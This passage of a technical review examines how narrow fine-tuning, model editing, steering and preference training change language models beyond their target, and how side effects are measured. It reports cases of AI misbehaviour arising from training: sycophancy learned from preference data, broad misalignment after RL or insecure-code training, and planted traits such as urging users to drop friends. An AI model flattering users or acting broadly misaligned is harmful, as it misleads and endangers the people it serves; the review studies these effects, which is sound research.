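| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
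| | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL caused far less forgetting than SFT in every row. It improved instruction following less than SFT did, so the smaller gain may explain part of its advantage there. But on the puzzles, its gain was more than twice as large as SFT's, with no measurable forgetting.

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO left the trade-off about the same, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. A simpler RL method that doesn't compare answers with one another also caused little forgetting. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data explain most of the difference.

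The data also have to stay on-policy. Forgetting remained severe when SFT used correct answers that the model had generated before training. When the team generated new answers with the current model at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This gives developers a useful option between ordinary SFT and RL, because it requires a way to pick out good answers but not a full RL system.

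Chen and colleagues only partly agree with the explanation in *RL's Razor*. Across 18 combinations of model, method and task, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. RL had the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting in all six pairings of model and task. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six pairings. For example, when the small Qwen model was trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own initial answers had a KL divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers had a KL divergence of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points.

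The 0.52 is not directly comparable with the R² of 0.71 because it pools different tasks. KL divergences on the arithmetic puzzles were often more than ten times those on the other two tasks, perhaps because the answers were longer. The team also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Still, a developer choosing between two SFT datasets would want the measure to rank them correctly, and in these experiments it usually did not.

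### Later tests

More recent work mostly supports the finding that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT produced the largest KL divergence and severe forgetting, while GRPO largely preserved the original model's abilities. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the effect of SFT depends on the match between teacher and student. SFT on answers from a Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, and the smaller Qwen3 model even beat the RL models on a test of graduate-level science questions. This fits the oracle result, since answers from a related model should be closer to what the student would have written.

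In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found an exception to the KL rule. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, and the RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. They suggest that forgetting depends more on the model's internal mechanisms. Of the attention heads (small components that move information between positions in a text) that mattered in the original model, about 68% still mattered after RL and 52% after SFT. However, they started RL from the SFT model instead of the original, so the RL model's KL divergence includes the effects of both stages. They also measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas *RL's Razor* predicts forgetting from divergence on the new task. They tested only one model and one new task, so the result casts doubt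 on the rule but isn't enough to reject it.

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies made RL look safer than it is by using old datasets, which the model may have seen during its original training, or a narrow range of tasks. They took models that read both images and text and trained them on five datasets released in 2025, one after another, with subjects including medical textbooks, navigation and financial charts. The models forgot substantially under RL, as they did under SFT. Chen and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a simulation. On-policy RL, which can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives, began to cause forgetting once the new behaviour was far enough from anything the model already did.

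### Learning from examples through the model's own answers

RL needs a way to score answers, and the developer of the medical assistant may only have examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, devised a method for this case, self-distillation fine-tuning. It uses the same model in two roles. The student sees only the question. The teacher sees the question and an example answer, with a request to answer in its own words. Training then repeats these steps:

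1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher, with the example in view, assigns probabilities to each possible next token along that answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The student therefore learns from its own answers, as in RL, but gets a correction at every token instead of one score at the end. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, because the student learned less from a fixed teacher, and using a direct copy of the student as the teacher made training unstable.

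The method depends on the teacher being good at the task and close to the original model. On the tool task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them when shown the example. The teacher's KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the examples.

In tests on chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning, the method was more accurate on the new task than SFT and did not significantly lower scores on the six benchmarks used in *RL's Razor*. A single model trained with the method on all three tasks in turn kept each skill as it learned the next, while the SFT model quickly lost earlier skills. Training the student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked less well, which again suggests that on-policy data matter.

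One result is close to the medical assistant's situation. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, scored 31.2% on medical questions before it was trained on examples that had answers but no written reasoning. SFT lowered its score to 23.5% and shortened its responses by nearly a third, while self-distillation raised the score to 43.7% and kept most of the length.

The method took about four times as long to run as SFT. With a 3-billion-weight model, it did worse than SFT because the model couldn't make good use of the example in its prompt. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) addresses this problem. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also struggled to teach large changes in style, such as getting a model to reason in writing for the first time. Answering medical questions directly is a smaller change that most assistants can already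 make on request, so the method seems well suited to it.

### Lost abilities and leaked traits

The evidence for on-policy training comes almost entirely from measurements of forgetting. The six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* test whether a model can still pick the right ending to a story, recall facts or write a working function. An assistant that had begun to give confident instructions for rewiring fuse boxes could get the same scores as before. *Retaining by Doing* includes two safety tests that measure behaviour, but the drops it reports average them with tests of ability.

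The KL divergence on the new task can't reveal leakage either. In the two-parameter illustration, the leaking solution and the confined one behave identically on medical inputs, so both have a divergence of 3.86 on them.

Some of what these studies count as forgetting may be leakage. Chen and colleagues also compared their models' chat answers with those of GPT-4. After SFT on arithmetic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 36.5% to 0.4%. After RL, the rates were 42.0% and 34.6%. A model that had only become less able would probably still win a few comparisons. It seems more likely that the SFT models treated ordinary requests as puzzles, though the paper includes no examples of their answers. If so, on-policy training prevented a severe and obvious case of leakage.

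A model trained on its own answers can still pick up subtler traits. In the self-distillation experiments, the student sometimes opened an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text, because the teacher had been given one and wrote that way. The team suppressed the habit, without reducing accuracy on the new task, by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training. Testing accuracy alone would not have shown whether the student had the habit. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, o3-mini also became broadly misaligned through RL, although it was learning from its own answers.

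Researchers could test whether on-policy training confines a change by teaching the same narrow behaviour with SFT, RL and self-distillation until it is equally common on the target inputs, then counting how often it appears on requests just outside them. For the medical assistant, they would ask each version about fuse boxes, tax returns and a dog's tablets, and check the content of the answers as well as their accuracy.

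## Updating only selected parts of the network

Putting adapters on a few layers is a coarse way to choose where to change a network. Researchers have made much finer choices, such as changing a single direction in one weight matrix, training a few hundred entries in a large memory, sending chosen examples to chosen weights, and blocking or boosting directions in a model's activations during training. These methods all assume that different parts of a network handle different things, so that changing the right part leaves other behaviour alone.

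### How ROME edits a fact

The best-studied case is correcting a single fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called ROME (rank-one model editing). It works on a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately.

Meng and colleagues treat the last weight matrix in such a layer, W, as a store of keys and values. The key, k, is the list of activations that enters W when the model has just read a subject such as "the Eiffel Tower". The value, v = Wk, is the list that comes out, which helps the model write "Paris" a few words later.

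The team used causal tracing to find the layers that matter for a fact. They added noise to the subject until the model could no longer give the answer, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. The decisive activations were in the middle feed-forward layers, at the last word piece of the subject.

Suppose a developer wants the model to believe that the tower is in Rome, an example that Meng and colleagues use themselves. The edit has three steps, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also applies to a different kind of network:

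1. Record the key k₁ for the tower.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v₁ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the output of W.
3. Add a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k₁ ≈ v₁.

The smallest Δ that does this exactly has rank 1:

Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁).

For any other key k, the layer's output then changes by

Δk = (v₁ − Wk₁) · (k₁ᵀk) / (k₁ᵀk₁).

The edit therefore spreads to other subjects in proportion to the overlap between their keys and the tower's, much as a training step spreads in proportion to the overlap between gradients. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that ROME also uses statistics of the keys in a large body of text to limit this spread. These statistics turn the update away from directions that many subjects share.

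Researchers usually score ROME and similar methods as Mitchell and colleagues did, on success, generalisation to paraphrases and locality (also called specificity). The standard test set, CounterFact, consists of false statements like the one about Rome. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The locality questions are hard because they are about things closely related to the subject, such as another Paris landmark.

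Meng and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning made every edit succeed in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, but nearly 90% of the model's answers about neighbours (subjects similar to the edited one) were then wrong. ROME was the only method they tested whose edits carried over to paraphrases and left most answers about neighbours unchanged.

### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

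Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers. It worked best in the middle layers, and they took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* challenges that inference. Its experiments overrode facts by editing layers other than those that causal tracing identified, and the tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit. The two findings are compatible, because middle layers can be a good choice on average even if tracing a particular fact does not help to choose among them.

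Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact stored in another without removing it. Finding the layers most active on medical questions therefore would not show the developer of the medical assistant which layers to train.

### AlphaEdit's projection

ROME's formula has no term for any particular fact that should stay the same. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, add a strict condition. They collect the keys of facts to preserve as the columns of a matrix K₀, and allow only updates that have no effect on those keys:

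(W + Δ')K₀ = WK₀, which requires Δ'K₀ = 0.

In practice, K₀ comes from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. The team breaks K₀K₀ᵀ down into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the preserved keys use it. They keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix U₀, and define

P = U₀U₀ᵀ.

Multiplying any update by P removes the part that acts on the directions the preserved keys use, so ΔPK₀ ≈ 0. The result is only approximate because the eigenvalues are small rather than zero.

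AlphaEdit then looks for the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖².

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and new values of the current edits, and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The three terms fit the new facts, keep the update small and protect the earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

Projection protects chosen outputs but requires a larger update, which can change other outputs more. In an invented example with keys of only two numbers, let the key to protect be (1, 0) and the key to edit be (0.6, 0.8). The plain rank-one update would change the protected output by 60% as much as the edited one. Projection removes the first number's effect on the update, so the protected output stays the same, but the update has to be 1.25 times as large to have its full effect on the edited fact. The output for a third key, (0, 1), which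 the developer forgot to list, now changes by 125% as much as the edited one, up from 80%. If the key to edit were (0.995, 0.1), almost identical to the protected one, the update would have to be ten times as large, and AlphaEdit's penalty on size would leave the edit incomplete.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches and compared several methods on CounterFact. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers.

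| Method | Success (%) | Success on paraphrases (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did best in every column, but specificity still fell by more than 21 points. The algebra protects only the keys in the sample, and those only approximately, so the neighbours of an edited subject may still be affected if their keys point in directions that the sample hardly uses. Specificity did not fall on ZsRE, a question-answering set whose locality questions are less closely related to the edits.

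### More edits, and longer answers

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports nearly the same scores as the original paper after 2,000 edits, then made further edits to the model. The table gives the success rate on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
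| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The test compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model with no preference between them would score about 50%. At 5,000 edits, all four models were close to that. GPT-J's near-complete recovery is strange, since more edits should not repair a ruined model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is an artefact of the evaluation. They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text even when the probability scores looked excellent. They fixed one fault in the published code that could cause this, but the problem remained, and they could not tell whether the code or the editing caused it.

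The edits damaged more than factual recall. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. The model's score on it dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, though none of the edits was meant to affect refusals.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer kinds of model, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, though it worked well on Qwen2.5-3B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that details of the architecture break the method's assumptions. But Phi-3 scored close to chance before any editing, so its result is weak evidence about the method.

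Even the success rate after a single edit depends heavily on how it is measured. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which a model was edited to correct questions it had answered wrongly, then asked the same questions again under ordinary conditions. Six editing methods, not including AlphaEdit, averaged 38.5% success in Llama 2 7B, whereas earlier evaluations typically reported about 96%. ROME reached 58.5%.

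Much of the gap came from teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as putting the correct answer into the model's input and checking the model's prediction at each position, so an early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. The usual tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B stop by itself, ROME's success fell from 95.4% to 47.8% on questions without further instructions. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one repeated Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over.

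After 1,000 consecutive edits, the average success rate across all methods and three models was 9.3%. ROME's was 0.1%, and the highest was 40.5%, from a constrained form of fine-tuning. Average locality was 21.3%. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, had perfect locality, but the edited model gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

These tests don't cover the consequences of an edited fact. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should also leave the tower out of a list of Paris landmarks and direct a visitor who wants to climb it to Italy. Researchers call this portability, and Yang and colleagues excluded it because it involves reasoning. ROME's formula suggests that an edit may not carry over in this way. The edit is tied to the key for the tower, but a request for Paris landmarks begins with the key for Paris, and the update affects that key only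 as far as the two overlap. The model could then place the tower in Rome or in Paris, depending on how the user asks.

### From facts to behaviours

A behaviour such as "answer medical questions directly" has no single subject whose key a developer could edit. Every medical question produces different keys, and the model may only start referring people to a doctor several sentences into an answer. The developer would have to edit a large set of keys and protect an even larger set that overlaps with it.

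Suppose that 95% of a typical medical key, measured by squared length, lies in directions that other requests also use. If the developer protects all of those directions, the projection leaves only 5% of the key for the edit, and the update must be about 4.5 times as large (1/√0.05) to have its full effect. With more overlap, there may be no usable direction left. This argument covers only one layer, and a real network could separate medicine from other subjects by combining several. But it suggests that success in editing a few thousand separate facts is weak evidence that the same method can make a broad change in manner.

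The harder tests used for facts apply better than the methods do to behaviour confined to one kind of input. A developer could score such behaviour as Yang and colleagues scored facts, by letting the model write whole answers, rewording the questions, and repeating the tests after later updates.

### Training a few slots in a large memory

Sparse memory fine-tuning starts from a model designed to store information in separate places. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its 22 feed-forward layers with a memory of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each word piece, the layer finds the slots whose keys best match the current activations and outputs a weighted average of their values. It has four sets of lookups, each of which reads 32 slots.

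Fine-tuning every slot that the new data touched still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The team therefore trained only those that the new data used unusually heavily. They borrowed a formula from document search, TF-IDF, which picks out words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere. For slot i, the score is

(share of the current batch's lookups that go to i) × log[ (N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1) ],

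where N is the number of background batches of ordinary text and nᵢ is how many of them used the slot. The experiments used 1,000 background batches. A slot that takes 2% of the lookups but appears in every background batch scores 0.02 × log 1 = 0. One that takes only 0.5% but appears in nine background batches scores 0.005 × 4.6 = 0.023, so it comes out ahead. Training updates the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

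Lin and colleagues taught the models 1,000 trivia facts one after another, training at most 500 slots at each step. They measured forgetting on Natural Questions, a different set of factual questions. Scores fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, when all three methods had taught the new facts equally well. Sparse memory fine-tuning also caused less forgetting than the other two when the team trained on Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single facts.

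The size of the gap depends partly on the setup. The memory model had its memory from the start of training, and began with better factual knowledge than the ordinary model used for LoRA and full fine-tuning. It also used a different optimiser. The team reports that sparse training still forgot less when all methods used the same optimiser, and that full fine-tuning of the memory model caused much worse forgetting, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result. They did not compare the method with replay, the more obvious alternative for a developer who has some old data.

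Most developers have a finished model without such a memory. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to a small Qwen model and trained it on medical exam questions. Its score rose by 2.5 percentage points, and both of their measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but also caused more forgetting. The paper did not compare the methods at equal gains, so some of the protection may come from learning less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) chooses slots by KL divergence instead of TF-IDF, and reports better retention when the new data give only a weak signal.

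These experiments measure knowledge and reasoning, and Lin and colleagues leave tasks beyond facts to future work. The choice of background text would be critical for the medical assistant. In the trivia experiment, ranking slots against the training questions instead of ordinary text caused significantly more forgetting. Ordinary web text may contain few requests for practical advice, so a slot that the model uses for every such request could look specific to medicine. Training that slot would also change the answer about the fuse box. As with replay, the background should therefore include requests from just outside the slice.

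### Routing gradients to chosen weights

With sparse memory, a formula picks the weights after seeing which ones the data use. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets the developer assign them in advance. Each category of training data gets a mask, a list with one number per weight, and the update becomes

θ − η · mask(x) ⊙ g(x),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A weight with a 0 in the mask ignores that example, and a weight with a 1 learns from it as usual.

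In the two-parameter illustration, a mask of (0, 1) for medical examples would hold *a* at zero and let training change only *b*. Training would then reach the confined solution, *a* = 0 and *b* = 8, without any examples from outside the slice.

Masking works in this example because *b* has no effect on non-medical inputs. In a real network, a mask controls which weights learn from medical examples, but not which inputs use those weights later. If the developer picked a weight that acts on all inputs, as *a* does, and confined all the medical training to it, that weight would rise to 8. The new behaviour would then appear in 98.2% of answers on every subject, compared with 50% of non-medical answers after ordinary training.

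Routing is more clearly useful if the developer wants to remove a skill later. If all the examples of that skill have trained the same part of the network, the developer can delete that part or switch it off for some users. For the medical assistant, this would be equivalent to the adapter with a switch, and would also need a router to decide when to turn that part on.

### Blocking or boosting a direction during training

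The persona features that OpenAI found are another possible target. If narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere by strengthening one internal direction, a developer could prevent training from strengthening that direction.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), removes the direction from the activations while the model trains. With d as a vector of length 1 for the unwanted concept, each list of activations h becomes

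h → h − (h · d)d.

If the developer removes the direction for malice during training, making the model more malicious can't lower the loss, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. The developer stops removing the direction once training ends.

Preventative steering tries to keep a model from learning a trait, such as flattery, by adding a vector for that trait to the model's activations during training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compute this persona vector by averaging the activations on answers that show the trait and subtracting the average on answers that don't. They leave the vector out when the model is in use. The method is inoculation prompting with a vector in place of the prompt, and it means the developer doesn't have to steer the finished model, which can have side effects.

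In the two-parameter illustration, removing the contribution of *a* during training leaves only *b* to learn, which again gives the confined solution. Suppose steering instead adds 6 to the logit on every training example. Training then stops when *a* = *b* = 1, and once the steering is removed, the new behaviour appears in 11.9% of medical answers and 4.7% of others. Steering therefore nearly eliminates the leakage but also removes most of the intended change. Like inoculation prompting, it can separate directness from rudeness, but it cannot separate directness about medicine from directness about other subjects, such as fuse boxes.

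Ablation needs a direction that the unwanted behaviour uses and the wanted one does not. In the earlier experiment, blocking shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that earlier tests of such methods mostly used small datasets with a misleading pattern built in. Their study, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used Dolci, a large public dataset for training chat models. They trained several open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.

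In theory, the best possible result of this kind of training is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where r is the reward implied by the preferences and β sets how strongly training holds the model near the original. If r is a sum of separate scores for accuracy, politeness, flattery and so on, the developer can remove one of them by training on

r'(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y),

where s measures the unwanted concept from the model's activations and λ sets the strength of the correction. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping, and compare it with steering, inoculation prompts and filtering the data. The subtraction removes the concept cleanly only if its score is independent of the others.

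Most of the methods worked well in a check with planted traits, such as bringing goblins into answers. They were less precise on habits that occur together in real data. The team targeted five formatting habits one at a time, trying to stop the model from learning to use bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal lines or em dashes. A program can count these exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a judge. Targeting one habit usually reduced the others too, as if the methods were acting on a general tendency towards decoration. Scores based on sparse-autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the targeted habit less.

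Steering had another weakness. The team steered models towards refusing while training them on preferred answers that sometimes complied with harmful requests. Afterwards, the same steering vector had less effect on the models. They had apparently adapted to counteract the vector instead of learning from the data as intended. Steering the rejected answers worked better.

### Sycophancy about physics

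The test closest to the medical assistant's problem concerned sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Bhalla and colleagues found that Dolci contained a group of prompts about speculative physics where the preferred answers were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Preference training made Llama more sycophantic on new prompts of this kind. The team then tried to prevent this and three other habits tied to particular kinds of prompt: questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing web links in answers about sensitive subjects.

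On average, the interventions reduced all four habits, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. The team reported the best intervention for each habit, which should have made a positive result more likely.

The team thinks sycophancy about physics is closely connected to sycophancy in general. On wider tests, the model was already highly sycophantic before preference training, which changed its sycophancy only slightly. Reward shaping brought sycophancy back to about its level before preference training, and a stronger correction lowered accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. The fan fiction results were similar. Filtering out the relevant examples didn't stop the habit from growing, and the team found many more examples of it in data from the earlier, supervised stage of training.

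This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The team did not report how each attempt to reduce sycophancy about physics affected sycophancy on other subjects. Groups of prompts like these often made up only about 0.1% of the data, so the effect may also have been too small for another model to detect reliably on a 1-to-7 scale.

Changing the model's behaviour everywhere was much easier. When the team used reward shaping to make all its answers more playful, playfulness rose steadily with the strength of the correction, but accuracy fell.

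## Searching for side effects nobody thought to test

Suppose the developer of the medical assistant wants to claim that training it changed nothing else. A test can support that claim only for the behaviours it measured, on prompts like the ones it used.

### What a clean result rules out

Imagine that the developer samples 300 answers to non-medical requests and finds no bad ones. If the true rate of bad answers is p and the samples are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

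(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

A model that gives one bad answer in a hundred would therefore pass the test about one time in twenty. At 95% confidence, the clean result rules out only rates above about 1%. For n clean samples the limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers. At a rate of 1%, an assistant that handles a million such requests a day would give 10,000 bad answers.

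The limit applies only to the mix of requests that the developer sampled. As with replay, a random sample can easily miss a rare kind of request. If the developer wrote the test questions by hand and left that kind out, drawing more samples from them will not reveal a side effect on it.

Testing more behaviours produces more false alarms, so a wide search needs a way to limit them. If a developer checks 200 behaviours and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten behaviours will seem to have changed even if none has.

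### Comparing two models without a list of behaviours

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, had a language model propose the differences, then tested each proposal on new answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Group a large set of prompts by subject, and have the original and the changed model answer them all.
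2. For each group, show a language model about 20 answers from each and ask it to describe how they differ. This description is the hypothesis.
3. Give a second language model the hypothesis and one new answer at a time, without revealing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
4. Keep the hypothesis if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

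The AUC measures separation. It is the chance that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the changed one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To correct for testing many hypotheses, the team sorts all M of them by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the last one whose p-value is at most 0.05 × (its position in the list)/M. They keep that hypothesis and every one before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the hypotheses kept should be false alarms.

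A hypothesis that passes is useful for telling the models apart, but not every clause in it has to be true.

To check the method, the team prompted a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as someone interested in music. In every run, at least one hypothesis from prompts on another subject identified the persona. These personas were strong, deliberate changes, so the team then tested the method on three real changes. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed.

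| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 groups) | Sentence openings from Wikipedia (50 groups) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The first change was reasoning distillation, in which DeepSeek trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked reasoning from its R1 model. The usual test for the first set of prompts measures how likely a model is to answer "yes" when asked whether it would make a given statement. For narcissistic statements, this probability rose by only 0.04, but one hypothesis separated the two models with an AUC of 0.90. The original model bluntly endorsed or rejected the statements and wandered into anecdotes, while the distilled model analysed their terms and social consequences step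 by step. Across the categories, the size of the change in probability was almost uncorrelated with how easily the hypotheses separated the models.

Some of this was foreseeable, since the training data consisted of step-by-step reasoning. The distilled model also rejected harm and deception more consistently, which was harder to foresee. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked this up from R1, which had learned from human feedback.

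The second change was ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, and here too the yes-or-no scores changed little, by only 0.015 on average. But the edited model kept drifting towards the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as exiles and political prisoners. One of the edits had taught it that Abel Seyler died in Tirana, the capital of Albania. Somebody who read the list of edits might have thought to test questions about Albania, but probably not questions about film actors.

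Researchers tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books and keep everything else. The search found no differences from the original model in personality or values, but the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong when completing sentences about people and organisations. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was small (an average AUC of 0.59) and depended on which model did the scoring. With two other scoring models, the total number of validated hypotheses fell from ten to one or two.

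The method is also insensitive to rare faults. Suppose that the changed model shows a new behaviour in a fraction f of its answers and otherwise matches the original exactly. Even a perfect judge can then reach an AUC of only

½ + f/2.

In the unlearning case, the weakest hypothesis that passed had an AUC of about 0.57. At that threshold, a behaviour appearing in fewer than about 14% of answers would go unnoticed, and the 20% rate of misalignment in GPT-4o after training on insecure code would barely be detectable. This kind of search can find changes that nobody listed, but it can't replace counting the rare and serious ones.

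### Steering one behaviour and measuring 67

If side effects followed a pattern, a developer could predict where to look for them. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how 67 behaviours, from showing initiative to detecting harmful intent, affect one another in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They made a steering vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their intended behaviour.

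They added each vector at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts, and another model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair, they fitted a line to the scores. The side effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

Δ_ij = w_i · M_ij,

where M_ij is the average slope of j's score against the steering strength, and w_i is the range of strengths that left the text fluent. All the slopes M_ij together form the cross-effect matrix.

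Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect. Steering one behaviour typically moved 22 to 33 others, and the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse, and this pattern accounted for around 64% of the variation in the matrix.

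A common way to guess at side effects is to measure how closely two steering vectors point in the same direction, using their cosine similarity. This explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects in new cases, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is the same whichever of the two vectors is used to steer, while the real effects often differ. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

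The forecasting method that Ong and colleagues devised treats the two behaviours differently. It represents the steered behaviour by its vector, v, and the affected one by a probe, r, which estimates the behaviour's score from the activations in a later layer. A matrix W, learned from ordinary answers, predicts how a change in the earlier layer carries through to the later one. The forecast is

(Wv_i) · r_j.

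An invented example, with two activations and W left out, shows how the signs can differ. Let thoroughness have the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and let admitting uncertainty have the vector (0, 1) and the probe (1, 1). Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. Steering towards thoroughness also raises admitting uncertainty by 1, but steering towards admitting uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 1. Someone relying on the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 0, would expect no effect in either direction.

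The method needs only one or two thousand ordinary answers from the model, whereas measuring the matrix took about 128,000 steered ones. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The predicted and measured rankings of side effects had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.39, although repeated measurements suggest that a perfect method could reach about 0.8 or 0.9. The abstract's description of side effects as "largely predictable" therefore seems too generous. The evaluation also left out 21 to 30 behaviours per model because their probes did not work well enough.

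These results apply only partly to fine-tuning, because steering changes a model's activations but not its weights. The persona experiments suggest that narrow training can act partly like steering. But a developer has the steering vector before using it, while nobody knows in advance which directions a training run will strengthen. Steering also acts on every prompt, whereas training can teach a model to behave differently on different inputs. So the share of behaviours that affect each other under steering is a poor estimate of how far a fine-tuned change will spread.

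### Links that later training brings out

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, studied fine-tuning directly and created the side effects themselves so they would know the cause. They wrote 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. The documents included encyclopedia entries, news articles and stories, and the team mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

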